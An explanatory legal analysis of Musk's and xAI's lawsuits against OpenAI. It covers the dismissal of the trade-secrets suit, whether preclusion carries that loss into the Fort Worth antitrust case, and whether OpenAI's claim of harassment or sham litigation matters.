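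Judge Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI with prejudice, according to *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026). She also refused xAI's request to submit a revised version in six months, according to heise online's *AI secrets*. She found the allegations insufficient even if true, so she did not have to examine whether they were.

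Pittman applied the same basic test in Fort Worth when he let the antitrust suit go ahead. In that case, X Corp and xAI could cite an agreement that Apple and OpenAI had publicly announced. The trade-secrets suit depended on what people inside OpenAI knew, which is much harder for a competitor to describe before discovery. The different results therefore do not necessarily mean that Pittman was more lenient.

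In July OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, Stanciuc reported. Federal trade-secrets law lets a judge award fees to a defendant if the plaintiff brought the claim in bad faith. A ruling that xAI did so would be some of the best support for OpenAI's claim of harassment, but it is unclear whether Lin has ruled on the request.

### Can OpenAI use these wins in Fort Worth?

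US courts have two main rules against fighting the same case twice. Claim preclusion bars a second suit over the same events, including claims the plaintiff could have brought the first time. Issue preclusion bars a party from reopening a specific question a court has already decided, even in a suit about something else.

Neither decision helps OpenAI much in the antitrust case. The Oakland jury decided when Musk should have sued over OpenAI's change of purpose, and Lin decided whether xAI had adequately alleged that OpenAI misused its secrets. X Corp and xAI can lose on both points and still prove that the integration agreement harmed competition.

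OpenAI also can't reuse the defence that won in Oakland, which was that Musk had sued too late. A plaintiff normally has four years to seek damages under federal antitrust law, and X Corp and xAI sued about 14 months after Apple and OpenAI announced their agreement.

The losses in Musk's other suits do not carry over to the Fort Worth case mainly because the facts differ. The plaintiffs differ too, since Musk brought the mission suit in his own name and his companies brought the Fort Worth one, but that is a much weaker reason. Courts sometimes hold that a company is bound by a judgment against the person who controls it, and xAI itself lost the trade-secrets suit.

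The antitrust claims that Gonzalez Rogers put on hold could be an exception if they are still pending. If she found that OpenAI had no monopoly power in generative AI chatbots, OpenAI could ask Pittman to hold xAI to that finding, because xAI is a party to both cases. He would first have to check that both cases concerned the same market over the same period, which matters because ChatGPT's share has changed so quickly. The Fort Worth trial is due in March, so the jury there may well decide the question before Gonzalez Rogers does.

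Evidence from one case can be used in another more easily than rulings can. Law360 reported that in December 2025 the parties agreed to bring the Texas judge any future disputes over using discovery from the Fort Worth case in a separate California suit against OpenAI. If Musk testifies in Fort Worth, OpenAI's lawyers can also question him about any inconsistent statements he has made under oath elsewhere.

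The trade-secrets complaint may also help OpenAI. xAI claimed there that it had technology worth stealing, but in Fort Worth it says that a shortage of prompts holds Grok back. OpenAI could ask the jury how both can be true. xAI could reasonably answer that a company can have good engineers and still lack users. It would have more trouble explaining itself if it had claimed in one case that Grok was already better than ChatGPT and told the jury in the other that Grok could not catch up.

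### OpenAI's claim of harassment

When OpenAI asked Pittman to dismiss the antitrust case in October 2025, it said that Musk was waging a "lawfare" campaign on several fronts, Law360 reported. In January 2026, OpenAI called the mission suit "baseless" and part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government.

The number of lawsuits gives OpenAI's accusation some support. Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed the federal one in August. His companies brought two more suits within about a month in 2025.

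Musk's repeated suits against OpenAI could be meant to hurt the company and still have legal merit. The mission suit was strong enough to reach a jury, and the antitrust suit survived a motion to dismiss, so "baseless" is too strong for either. The word fits the trade-secrets suit better, since Lin gave xAI a second chance and still found no plausible claim. xAI also has an ordinary commercial reason to sue, because it competes with OpenAI for users.

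X Corp and xAI answered OpenAI's October motion mainly by arguing that their claims had merit, Law360 reported that month. It is unclear whether they have replied directly to the accusation of harassment.

OpenAI also turned the accusation into legal claims in April 2025, when it countersued Musk in the Oakland case for unfair business practices and interference with its business. It relied partly on his $97.4 billion bid for its assets that February, which it called a sham. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the counterclaims. It is unclear whether any remain. The jury's finding that Musk sued too late would not by itself decide whether he had harassed OpenAI.

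### Does Musk's motive matter?

A plaintiff's motive for suing is not part of an antitrust claim. X Corp and xAI have to prove what OpenAI did and how it harmed them, and OpenAI's intent matters to some of the claims.

The Supreme Court has even allowed plaintiffs to sue when their own conduct was questionable. In Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts (1968), it let muffler dealers sue over restrictive agreements they had willingly signed and profited from, reasoning that private suits deter violations even when the plaintiff is no better than the defendant.

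Motive can matter if OpenAI argues that the lawsuits are unlawful. In the leading case, Columbia Pictures sued a hotel owner for renting videodiscs to guests and lost. The hotel owner said the suit was a sham meant to stifle competition. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable plaintiff could realistically have expected to win, and that a court should consider the plaintiff's motive only after finding this. Columbia had reasonable grounds to sue, so its motive made no difference.

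Under that test, OpenAI would struggle to attack the Fort Worth suit while that suit is heading for trial. It might do better by attacking the lawsuits as a group. Some appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, ask instead whether the plaintiff filed a long series of suits without regard to their merit. Three or four lawsuits may be too few for this approach, particularly when one has reached a jury and another has survived a motion to dismiss.

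Pittman could also punish the plaintiffs or their lawyers under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which forbids filing court papers to harass an opponent. But the Fifth Circuit has said that judges should not ordinarily penalise a well-founded complaint just because the plaintiff had a bad motive.

The harassment argument may therefore help OpenAI most by making jurors doubt Musk as a witness. But judges often exclude evidence that a plaintiff sues frequently, because jurors might reject a good claim out of irritation with the plaintiff. OpenAI would have a better chance of using a specific message in which Musk said he wanted the lawsuit to damage the company, if such a message exists and has not been deleted.
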